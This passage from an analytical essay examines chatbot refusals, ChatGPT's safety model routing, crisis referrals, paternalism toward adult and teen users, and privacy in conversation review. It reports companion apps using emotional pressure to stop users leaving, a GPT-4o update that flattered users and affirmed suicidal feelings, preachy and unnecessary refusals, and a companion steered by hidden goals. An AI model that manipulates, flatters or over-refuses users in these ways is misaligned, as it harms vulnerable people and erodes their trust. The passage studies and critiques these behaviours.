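In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how refusals affect people who use chatbots for mental health support. They count as a refusal any reply that fails to engage with a request as the user would expect in context. In a "hard" refusal, the chatbot says something like "I can't help with that", while in a "soft" one it steers the conversation elsewhere. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the US. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

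Only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking support, so the survey's ratings are reactions to other people's experiences, which the researchers had collected from news stories and Reddit. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users gave these refusals an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Both averages are close to neutral, although the researchers acknowledge that most of their cases were negative.

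The interviews are more useful, because they show where a refusal can go wrong. Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five stages.

| Stage | What one user described | What participants suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Articles and friends had led him to think of ChatGPT as a friend | Explain early on what the chatbot can and cannot do |
| Trigger | He mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor | Ask what the user means before refusing |
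| Wording | She felt shame when the chatbot called a subject inappropriate | Present the limit as the system's, not the user's fault |
| Referral | She found advice to "take a walk outside" insensitive to disabled people | Suggest local services and let the user choose |
| Aftermath | He understood the reason but still felt that nobody could help him | Check in with the user later |

A short message can hurt so much partly because of what the user expects from the chatbot. One user saw the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not take his side in an online quarrel. Tang and colleagues argue that the same refusal may do more harm in a product that has encouraged intimacy without making its limits clear. A benchmark that only checks whether the model refused the right requests would not detect this difference.

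Gently worded refusals do not always help. One user came to prefer hard refusals because she could recognise them. She called soft ones "camouflage" because stock phrases appeared in what looked like the usual conversation, and she could no longer tell what was going on.

The professionals were more willing to accept the downsides of a refusal. They generally thought a chatbot should send someone in crisis to a person, though one said it might feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". One user came to agree. He was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but he later wished he had listened sooner. However, he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The same advice may be much less useful to someone who cannot reach or afford care, which is one reason people turn to chatbots.

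### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot suddenly ends an emotionally charged conversation for safety reasons, especially without a transition or a proper close. They call it secondary because it comes from the protective measure rather than the original problem.

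Ni and Yang describe a user who tells a chatbot something painful, receives a warm response, and begins to feel safe. Then a guardrail detects danger and the chatbot switches to a scripted reply. The user takes this as rejection just when they most need support, and may feel ashamed or give up on seeking help from anyone. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without preparing the client, which the profession regards as abandonment.

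This concept has little measurement behind it. Ni and Yang's paper is a viewpoint with no new data. Its main illustration is one anonymous post from the social network RedNote, whose writer had found "100% unconditional empathy" in a chatbot before a safety warning interrupted. The post cannot show how the writer would have felt without the interruption or how long the distress lasted. The comparison with therapy is also loose, as Ni and Yang accept, because a chatbot has no professional accountability and has not agreed on goals with the user.

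Several users in Tang and colleagues' interviews experienced refusals as rejection, which supports part of the idea. The interviews offer less evidence that refusals cause lasting harm or lead people to give up on help, and one user moved to Gemini instead. Ni and Yang want researchers to separate the effect of an abrupt refusal from that of the user's existing vulnerability. A trial could do this by randomly giving users an abrupt or a gradual version of the same refusal, then asking how they were doing a day and a month later.

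### When ChatGPT switched models in mid-conversation

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

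By the end of the month, users had noticed the model switches. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switches were temporary and applied one message at a time. If the system judged a message sensitive, a different model answered, and the user's chosen model could return for the next one. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress.

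In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex found that ChatGPT was sending some prompts to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The technology site The Decoder reported that in Lex's tests, harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the chatbot's persona. Others reported similar results, but one user's tests cannot show what share of all switches were unnecessary.

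ChatGPT switched models without asking users first. The Decoder reports that it did not notify them of the switch either, but at least one user did see a notice. A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes a message saying that GPT-5 had answered, while the menu still showed GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked for its warmth.

ChatGPT subscribers objected that they were paying to choose a model but could not stop ChatGPT from switching them to another. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides". Another forum user, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, said the replacement was more limited and disrupted ongoing projects. But many users and experts welcomed the safety features, according to BusinessGhana's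 *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*.

The critics had two different complaints. A clear notice beside each switched reply would have dealt with the secrecy, but not with the loss of choice. (Whether adults should be able to opt out is a question for the next section.)

OpenAI kept switching models for sensitive messages but soon changed which model received them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 3 update made the faster GPT-5 Instant as good as the reasoning model at handling distress, so ChatGPT began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant instead. ChatGPT still named the active model only when asked.

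In December, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it was ending automatic switching to a reasoning model for users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Storyboard18 (2025) took this to mean that the safeguard for emotional conversations was gone, which is doubtful because OpenAI had stopped relying on the reasoning model for those conversations two months earlier. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still moves sensitive messages between models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users can no longer choose the model at the centre of the dispute.

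A model can also patronise people without any switch. Entrepreneur reported that some users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT assumed they were panicking although they only wanted information, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI conceded in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the previous model could be preachy and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. When someone asked why they could not find love in San Francisco, that model began by assuring them that they were not broken. OpenAI said the new version would cut such reassurances, along with unnecessary refusals.

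### Grief for a changed companion

Users can lose a model permanently, as well as for a single message. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of their posts on X, from 381 accounts over nine days, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. About 27% showed attachment to the model, and 13% mentioned relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

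These people had joined a protest, so the percentages do not measure how many ordinary users grieved, or for how long. The study suggests that anger and grief had different sources. About half of the posts that used words such as "forced" demanded rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Grief was about equally common in both groups. If that pattern holds, giving users a choice would make them less angry but would not console those who still lost a companion. Lai treats the finding as tentative because few posts used such words.

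OpenAI presented the August change as technical progress, so the harm was not clearly caused by a safeguard. But users could miss a companion just as much if it were withdrawn for safety reasons. Lai suggests that companies keep older models available or let users carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. OpenAI did bring GPT-4o back for a time, then gave about two weeks' notice before removing it permanently. Keeping an old model would be a poor remedy, though, if the model was doing harm.

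### After the crisis number appears

When a chatbot shows a crisis line, the outcome depends on whether the person calls, who answers and what they do next. Most of the evidence here comes from the crisis system, not chatbots. Tang and colleagues note that US crisis lines may intervene without the caller's consent in some situations, such as when they detect imminent risk. They may trace the caller's location, request a welfare check or have police sent. News reports cited in the paper describe harm after police responded to families' requests for mental health help, particularly in heavily policed communities.

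One interviewee had used 988 and found that the service checked her location. She considered this an invasion of privacy, and the risk of it now makes the line less useful to her. If a chatbot shows her the number again, it is referring her to a service she already considers unsafe.

These accounts show how a referral can lead to harm, but they don't show how often it does, or that most calls end badly. Even good figures on people who call a crisis line would not establish how often chatbot referrals lead to harm, because someone who decides to call wants to talk to a person, while someone who confided in software may have been avoiding that.

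The Sona study includes only one welfare check, which is too few to show what usually happens to people after a visit. The referral counts that some US states require also cannot show what usually happens after a referral. A company could learn more by asking users a few days later whether they had contacted anyone and what happened.

A police visit can also make the person lose a source of support. A psychologist in Tang and colleagues' study said that clients often felt betrayed when she had to act on a suicidal disclosure, and that some vowed to tell her nothing more. She could hope to repair the relationship over later sessions. If a reviewer the user has never met arranges the visit, the two have no relationship to repair, and the user may stop talking to the chatbot.

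### The harm of carrying on

A chatbot that never steps in can do more harm than the safeguards do. The Decoder reports that a spring 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and that OpenAI withdrew the update. People strongly attached to the chatbot seemed especially vulnerable, so some of those who most wanted to keep using GPT-4o may have been at the greatest risk from it.

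OpenAI had clinicians compare replies from GPT-4o and the October 2025 version of GPT-5 in difficult conversations. They found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide or self-harm, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 39% fewer about other serious mental health problems. Honouring a user's choice of GPT-4o could therefore have left someone in danger with a worse reply.

The figures do not fully justify the September switching. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were hard, and clinicians judged the text of the replies, not how users felt when a familiar model was replaced. The comparison also does not cover the harmless messages that Lex found ChatGPT was rerouting. Switching those could annoy or hurt users with little safety benefit. A service has to compare both kinds of error, using the false alarm rates and thresholds described earlier, and to do so it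 needs an estimate of the harm its interventions cause.

### Gentler ways to step in

A chatbot can refer users to help without ending the conversation. In a sample reply published by OpenAI, ChatGPT responds to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It says that this is not happening, offers breathing and grounding exercises, suggests a professional or a trusted friend, and mentions the 988 crisis line. It then asks which part feels most frightening. The reply also tells the user that they are not being judged. Such reassurance may comfort someone in terror, but similar wording irritated people who had only asked a question, so the service still has to tell these users apart.

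Ni and Yang set out a longer sequence, the Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot explains its safety limits before any crisis. When it detects danger, it slows the conversation, acknowledges the user's feelings and says in plain language that a rule may restrict the topic. It then offers two to four options, such as a calming exercise, a draft message to a friend or a plan to call a helpline. It takes responsibility for the limit, helps the user prepare for the next step, checks that the plan suits them and explains how to return to the conversation.

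How the chatbot explains the limit matters. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees liked that Replika apologises and says it is still learning to talk about the topic. This avoids blaming the user, but it is misleading if the real reason is a safety rule. Ni and Yang's wording, that the limits are "about how I'm designed, not about you", is accurate and kinder than a bare refusal.

One professional proposed offering a simple choice by asking whether the person would be more likely to use 988 or a text line. Another suggested that the chatbot later ask whom the user had called, because people do not like to disappoint someone they have a relationship with. Such a follow-up might work, but it would use the user's attachment to pressure them and could shame someone who had been too frightened to call.

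Neither paper tests a working version of these designs. Tang and colleagues discussed six suggestions with their interviewees, who could say what appealed to them but not how they would react in a crisis. Ni and Yang call for randomised trials and warn that a gradual ending might prolong a dangerous conversation. Even if a chatbot ends a conversation gradually and with sympathy, it should refuse from the start to tell a user what dose would be lethal.

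OpenAI has tested a related approach, in which ChatGPT refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest with care. To see whether extra caution would spoil ordinary chats, the company compared replies written with and without its safety summaries and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. This is reassuring about everyday conversation, but it does not show how the approach affects a grieving or angry user whom the software wrongly judges to be in danger.

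In Case B, the chatbot could pause the ghost story to ask the writer a question, then resume at the same line if the writer says that none of it is real. A person in danger could give the same answer, so the chatbot might have to ask again if the story came closer to real life.

In Case A, the chatbot could keep talking with the user while it offered a crisis line, a text service or help writing a message to a friend, and could ask what made each option hard to use. If the user turned down every option and still meant to die on Friday, better wording would not be enough, and the service would have to decide whether to act against the user's wishes.

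## When a service may override an adult user's choice

If the user in Case A refuses every offer of help, the service can accept the refusal and keep talking, or it can contact someone without the user's consent. Many people would want it to contact someone, but far fewer would want it to call a relative of the widowed adult in Case C about the evenings spent with a companion chatbot. Both users are adults who want to be left alone, so something else must explain the difference.

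### Self-government, settings and requests

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes autonomy, or self-government, as the capacity to live by one's own reasons and motives rather than ones that come from manipulation or other distorting forces.

Control over an app's settings is different from control over a conversation. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. They could leave whenever they liked, but some felt "pushed" when Day kept returning to a subject. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted to learn that Day had been steering them.

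A setting may also do less than it appears to. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected twelve open-source projects for building companions and assistants. Some enforced the user's limits in program code, while others only gave the language model a written instruction, which it might not follow. A user who had told a companion to stop sending unprompted messages could not tell from the conversation whether code enforced that limit.

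Respecting users' autonomy also doesn't require giving them everything they ask for. If a chatbot refuses to say what dose would be lethal, the company has limited what it supplies, but the user still decides what to do. The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT's model switching. A company may decline to let an older model answer someone in acute distress, especially if that model gives worse replies, provided it tells the user. When a message is emotional but doesn't suggest acute distress, switching models has little safety benefit, so an adult who has chosen a model should be able to opt out.

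The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will do them good. Showing a crisis line on the screen hardly interferes with the user. Notifying a friend the user nominated has the user's consent, and reporting a threat against someone else to the police is meant to protect that person. But a company that contacts a relative the user never named, to keep the user alive, is acting paternalistically and needs a justification.

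### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's test

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" (quoted in Arneson, 1980, *Mill versus Paternalism*). The principle still permits advice and persuasion, so a chatbot could keep urging the user in Case A all night to call someone.

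In *On Liberty*, Mill considers a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. He says that if there is no time for a warning, anyone may seize them and turn them back. This hardly infringes their liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and they do not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill would warn them and let them decide, because only they can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. He makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

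The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built a general test on these exceptions in a 1971 article, reprinted as part of *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. A choice is fully voluntary if the person knows the relevant facts and acts without coercion or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, alcohol or immaturity make it less voluntary. Feinberg would let the state stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. This position is called soft paternalism, while hard paternalism also allows interference with fully voluntary choices.

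In the bridge example, a soft paternalist would hold the walker back long enough to learn whether they knew about the danger. A walker who knew and wanted to die could then go on. A hard paternalist might still keep holding them back.

Feinberg also imagines a doctor who refuses to prescribe a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly insists that the drug is harmless, the state may side with the doctor, because the patient would not be doing what he thinks he is doing. If the patient wants the drug because it is harmful, his choice is so odd that others may presume he is not thinking clearly, until an impartial panel finds that he is. But a patient who knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it should generally be allowed to decide for himself.

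The widowed adult in Case C probably resembles the patient who accepts the risk, unless they hold mistaken beliefs about the companion, such as that it could never change or shut down. The user in Case A is closer to the patient who wants to be harmed. Feinberg holds that we must always presume a wish to die is nonvoluntary and harmful to others until the contrary is shown, which he says is possible in some cases.

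Mill and Feinberg were writing mainly about the state, which can imprison people, while a chatbot company cannot and its users can leave. But Feinberg's test depends on a fair hearing about whether the choice is really the person's own, not whether it is wise. No company described in the earlier sections offers users such a hearing before it contacts a third party.

### An argument for overriding

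A soft paternalist could defend overriding a user's choice as follows:

1. The user faces grave harm.
2. The choice that leads to the harm may not be voluntary.
3. The service can tell that this is the user's situation.
4. The step it plans to take will help.
5. No milder step would do.

If all five premises are true, the service may take the step without the user's agreement.

The harm in Case A is death. In Case B, the dark role-play about a ghost, there may be no harm at all. Losing one's friends, as the person in Case C may be doing, is serious even when nobody is about to die, but it happens slowly enough for the service to ask questions and for the person to change course. An outsider also cannot easily judge how much the evenings with the companion are worth, which Feinberg calls the "intimately personal factor" in any decision about risk.

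Deciding when a choice is voluntary is harder. Feinberg presumes that a choice to die is not voluntary, but he allows evidence to rebut this. If the wish to die were itself proof of a disordered mind, the reasoning would be circular, since nobody could then show that they had chosen death freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia also defends a short intervention on the grounds that people know they are prone to depression and would agree beforehand to let others check for it. That seems right for most people, but some would refuse, and a service cannot tell in advance who they are.

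Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg's later work requires a choice to be "voluntary enough", a standard that rises with the size and permanence of the harm. A grieving person's choice to spend an evening with a companion chatbot might therefore be voluntary enough, while a choice to die might not. Feinberg also protects nonvoluntary choices that are not dangerous, such as a drunk person's decision to walk home along a safe road. So even if the person in Case C used the companion compulsively, the compulsion alone would not justify cutting them off.

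The service may also be wrong about the danger. In the starting case, only 19% of flags were correct. The software looked for suicidal thoughts and could not establish whether anyone's choice was voluntary. A soft paternalist can reply that the service may intervene to find out whether a choice is voluntary, but this justifies only steps that help it find out. A trained person who telephones the user can ask whether they have been drinking, what happened this week and whether they have felt this way before. The service learns none of this by messaging the user's sister unless she then talks to the user and reports back. In Case B, the natural way to find out is to ask the user a question outside the story, and contacting a relative would be premature.

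There is little evidence about whether taking a step the user doesn't want helps them. In the Sona study, only one alert led to a welfare check, and the outcome was unclear. Such a step would most plausibly help by giving the worst of the crisis time to pass, for example if a sister stays with the user through Friday. But her presence could make the crisis worse if the user is planning to die partly because of their family.

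The service must also have tried milder steps properly before it overrides a user's choice. A user who refuses the crisis line may accept it a few hours later, or if the service offers it more skillfully. On Tuesday the service still has time to offer a call from a clinician, but if the user has refused everything by Thursday night, the case for telling someone is much stronger. The service can't rely on the date, because the user could act sooner or stop replying. In Case C the service will nearly always have a milder step left, such as asking the person how much time they want to spend with the companion.

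The argument therefore supports a brief intervention in Case A, once a person has confirmed that the danger looks real and the user has refused help, but not in Case C. In Case B, the answer depends on what the writer says when asked.

Arneson would allow more interference than Feinberg. He argues that an absolute ban on hard paternalism is implausible, because a slight interference may protect an enormous good. If someone has shown that they are calm and informed and still wants to die, Feinberg would let them go ahead, while Arneson's argument leaves room to delay them. A chatbot service will rarely face such a clear case, since it can hardly establish from a chat that a choice to die is voluntary. But it should not assume that a user's later gratitude would justify intervening. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, the present self has the right to decide, even if an older self would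 disagree.

### The argument against overriding

Adults are allowed to make bad decisions about their own lives. In a note to *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg favours a reading of Mill on which people have a right to be wrong and "to go to hell" on their own. Thaddeus Pope defends hard paternalism under certain conditions, but he counts among the strongest objections to it that people are usually the best judges of their own good and that they develop by making choices. A Kantian would add that forcing a rational adult to be safe treats them as a means to their own good.

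Stick (1988), in *Book Review*, criticises Feinberg for comparing a person's autonomy to a nation's sovereignty, because individuals depend on one another far more than nations do. A suicide can devastate a family. But protecting the family is not a paternalistic reason to intervene, and the same reasoning would also apply to a divorce or a dangerous sport.

The opponent also has reason to distrust the company's motives. Families have sued several AI companies after relatives died by suicide following long conversations with chatbots. A needless message to someone's sister is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so a company worried about being sued has a reason to intervene too often when suicide comes up. In Case C, the company may have a commercial reason to intervene too little, because a person who talks to the companion every night is a good customer. An intervention made for legal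 reasons can still save a life, but a company with these incentives should not be the only judge of when to intervene.

The strongest objection to letting a service report what users say is that users can no longer fully confide in it. This affects every user, including the great majority whom the service would never report. A policy of telling relatives might therefore help whenever a user has already disclosed a plan, but lead fewer people to disclose one.

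People still see therapists even though therapists also break confidence in an emergency, but some people choose a chatbot because they will not take that risk. Fewer of these users would probably stop confiding in it if they had chosen whom the service could tell.

### When the product shapes the choice

The argument against overriding assumes that the choice is the user's own. A companion can undermine that assumption by pressing people to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six apps responded to a goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the users and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then judged whether the companion's reply used emotional pressure, such as by implying that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer.

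| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%. Both figures come from very short chats with simulated users, so they do not measure how often people who have used an app for months get such replies. The companies also may not have planned these replies, since a model playing a clingy character might produce them unprompted. But Flourish's result suggests that an app can work without them.

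The researchers then tested whether the replies kept people chatting. They had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. After the ordinary goodbye, people on average stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie said there was one more thing to say before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even the least effective manipulative message, in which Jessie claimed to exist only for the user and begged them not to go, kept people for 42 seconds.

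The hint of something unsaid made people curious, and anger led them to write more after all five messages. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they meant to leave, so some of what counts as engagement was people trying to leave. Many stayed polite, even after the companion had "grabbed" them by the arm.

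The extra time was short, and the experiment does not show that such messages create dependence. Participants also said goodbye because the study told them to, which is different from wanting to go to bed. Still, the experiment shows that one sentence can keep people in a conversation longer without making it more enjoyable.

If a companion pleads with the widowed adult in Case C to stay every night, their long evenings with it are weaker evidence of what they want. The company should change the companion's replies before it restricts the user. Mill similarly thought that alcohol sellers' interest in encouraging excess was "a real evil" that justified restrictions on them, but he opposed making drink scarce to protect drinkers from themselves. Once the pleading has stopped, the service can ask the user how they want to spend their evenings and give more weight to the answer.

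### Agreeing in advance

A user can avoid part of this conflict by deciding beforehand what should happen in a crisis. Feinberg's later work discusses the classic example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could hear the sirens without following them. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is a modest version for chatbot users. It respects autonomy better than an unexpected call does, because the user decides while calm and chooses who will be told.

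Someone who has had several episodes of depression, knows how they start and trusts a sister has good reason to enrol, but someone in a first crisis may never have considered it. A person with no close friends has nobody to name, and a person who uses a chatbot to keep their family out of their troubles will probably not enrol. The people hardest to reach in an emergency may therefore be the least likely to have enrolled. A service could enrol a few more of them by letting them choose a call from a clinician instead of a message to someone they know.

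Users may also change their minds about the person they named. On an ordinary day, a cancellation should take effect at once, because friendships end and someone who named a controlling partner under pressure needs to be able to remove that partner quickly.

The decision is harder when a user cancels their earlier consent minutes after a warning that the service may contact their sister. Feinberg's theory allows an earlier voluntary choice to bind a later one, so the service could go ahead. Mill, however, would not enforce a contract in which someone sold themselves into slavery, because that single act would give up all their later freedom. Letting a sister know about one crisis gives up very little by comparison, though an irrevocable agreement that the company may do whatever it thinks best would give up far more.

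When users enrol, a service could ask them whether a cancellation during a review should take effect immediately or after a delay, perhaps of a few hours. During the delay, a trained person would call and ask why the user cancelled. The writer in Case B could explain the ghost story and stop the notice. If the user in Case A did not answer, the service would follow the earlier instruction. Users could also stop the notice by saying that their contact had become a danger to them, although a user living with that contact might not be free to talk. The delay might also discourage people from enrolling, so a company would need to test it.

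### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had told ChatGPT, which was playing a therapist called Harry, how much danger she was in, but had not told her parents, her best friend or her actual therapist. Months after her death, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations on her laptop.

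ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line to the daughter of journalist Laura Reiley, but it is unclear whether the daughter contacted it. Reiley has asked whether the chatbot should have told someone, and she believes it kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

Much of the argument for overriding applies here. The harm was her death, which a referral did not prevent, and her depression gave others reason to doubt that her choice was voluntary. She was also seeing a therapist, who could have assessed the danger. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to someone trained to do that. OpenAI had no system for making that connection at the time.

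It is less certain that a rule requiring the chatbot to tell someone would have saved her. If she had known about the rule, she might not have confided in ChatGPT, and her therapist would have learned nothing more. Without ChatGPT to confide in, she might have told a person, as her mother's account suggests. The conversations cannot show which would have happened.

A rule on automatic reporting would also have to cover people who write similar things and survive, and disclosure would harm some of them. That is a reason for caution, but a service should still do more than give a crisis number. A chatbot can ask a user in this position whether their therapist knows, ask again if the answer is no, and help them write the message. It can also invite them early on to list the therapist as a contact, before they have decided to hide how bad things are. Rottenberg might have refused all of this,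 but she would at least have had a way to tell someone without having to start the conversation herself.

### Users under 18

Mill's principle does not protect children from interference for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Mill puts the burden of proof on whoever objects to protecting a child. Feinberg says immaturity makes a choice less voluntary, but he also warns that children past a certain age will not become capable adults if others keep treating them as children. A service may therefore do more to protect a 16-year-old than it would to protect an adult, but it should still leave a teenager some room to make decisions.

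Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, after five pilot interviews. Each read excerpts from real Character.AI conversations donated by users aged 13 to 21. Parents tended to judge a conversation by a single event, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence.

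The two groups also differed on when to tell a parent. Experts generally wanted to do so only in a crisis. One thought no teenager would willingly use a companion that logged everything for their parents, and others noted that some parents would overreact. Many parents also wanted to hear about drugs, sex, bullying or disturbing characters, and one asked for a notice about "even the most minor" conversation. Both groups preferred a summary to a raw transcript, with advice on how to talk to the child.

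Whether a service should alert parents immediately or wait for a pattern depends on the danger. A parent needs to know about an explicit suicide plan the first time the teenager mentions it, because waiting could be fatal. One expert would have the service report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would, while another would have it respond to a passing mention with a hotline and tell the parents if it recurred. For loneliness or romantic role-play, the experts' preference for waiting makes more sense, because one sad evening is little evidence of how a teenager is doing, and an alert could stop them from confiding again.

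The study is small, and "expert" could mean someone with a relevant degree whom the researchers recruited online. It also did not ask teenagers what they thought of being reported. Their views matter even if parents have the final say, since a teenager who objects can move to another app. A service needs another adult or a professional to contact when a parent may be the danger.

### Which controls fit which risk

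Adult users should have less control over a safeguard when the danger is more serious and better established. The less control they have, the more the company should have to do to check and explain its decisions. These rules don't cover threats to other people, because the harm principle already allows interference to prevent them.

| Situation | What the service may do | What the user controls |
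|---|---|---|
| Heavy use with no sign of danger, as in Case C | Ask about the user's goals and offer reminders | Opts in to reminders and can turn them off |
| Dark or ambiguous messages, as in Case B | Ask a question outside the story and show a crisis line | Adjusts the sensitivity, down to a fixed minimum |
| Likely acute risk, as in Case A | Have a trained person contact the user, then alert anyone the user has named | Decides beforehand whom to name, gets notice first and can reply |
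| Confirmed, imminent danger after the user has refused every offer of help | Contact a relative or emergency services as a last resort | Gets notice if that is safe, an explanation and an appeal |

A sensitivity setting would let a horror writer work without seeing a crisis message every few pages. The setting needs a minimum because a person planning suicide could also turn it down. Even at the minimum, the service would respond to an explicit statement of suicidal intent that the user made outside a story. Program code should enforce the setting, for the reason Feng and colleagues give.

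The service should warn the user early enough for them to explain a misunderstanding. If the warning might lead them to act immediately, a trained person could give it by phone and stay on the line.

Unlike a blocked account, a police visit cannot be reversed on appeal, so the company must review the decision before contacting the police. A second reviewer who has not seen the first reviewer's decision should confirm that the danger is imminent and that milder steps have failed. If the company later finds that it was wrong, it should correct what it told others and ensure that the mistaken flag is not used as evidence the next time the user is in distress.

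## Privacy when conversations are watched

Harms that develop slowly show up only in long records of intimate conversation. To detect the pattern in Case C, a company would have to keep months of the widowed adult's evening conversations, which would be close to a diary of their grief. It would need the same record for every other user, since it cannot know in advance whose conversations will show harm.

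OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes about earlier warning signs, kept for a limited time as a compromise between storing everything and storing nothing. OpenAI reports that, in difficult test cases spanning several conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in a later, harmless conversation.

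### Three kinds of reading

Companies examine conversations for different purposes, and a user may accept one and object to another. The table shows how this works for personal ChatGPT accounts.

| | Automated scanning | Human reading for safety | Human reading to improve the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets examined | Conversations in general | Flagged conversations | A selection of conversations |
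| Possible benefit to the user | A safer reply or a crisis line | Help from another person | Better replies in future |
| General opt-out | None described | None described | Yes, in the settings |

Someone who writes about suicide may be glad that a trained reviewer reads the message and alerts a friend, but they have not agreed to let a contractor read it to judge the chatbot's tone. Another user may be happy to help improve the model but dread a phone call about their safety. Automated scanning may feel less intrusive because no person learns anything, but in a service with human review, it is also how conversations are sent to reviewers.

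### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI could improve them (Cox, 2026). The report, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

Project Lily evaluated ChatGPT's replies and was separate from the teams that look for threats and self-harm, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Contractors checked whether a reply answered the question and marked it down for faults such as condescension, flattery, too many emojis or claims of human experience, such as "I know what that's like". This work could make ChatGPT safer for people who confide in it, but it did not include checking whether the user was safe.

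A contractor might still come across a suicide plan. The company should give contractors a way to report it, but the company would then have to identify the user, which removing the username was meant to prevent.

The contractors did not see usernames, but a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user appeared above the prompt, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The article reports that this summary sometimes showed what the user had used the chatbot for before and where they might live. OpenAI said a model called Privacy Filter removed personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through.

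The filter masks eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI, which uses an adapted version internally, reports that the public version found about 98% of the details it was supposed to find on a standard test. If it missed each detail independently about 2% of the time, a conversation with 20 of them would have about a one in three chance of reaching a reader with at least one still visible.

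A person can also be recognisable without any of these details. If the widowed adult in Case C writes that they taught at the island's only school and that their husband kept the lighthouse there, a neighbour would still know who they were, even if the filter worked perfectly. OpenAI says that the filter "is not an anonymization tool".

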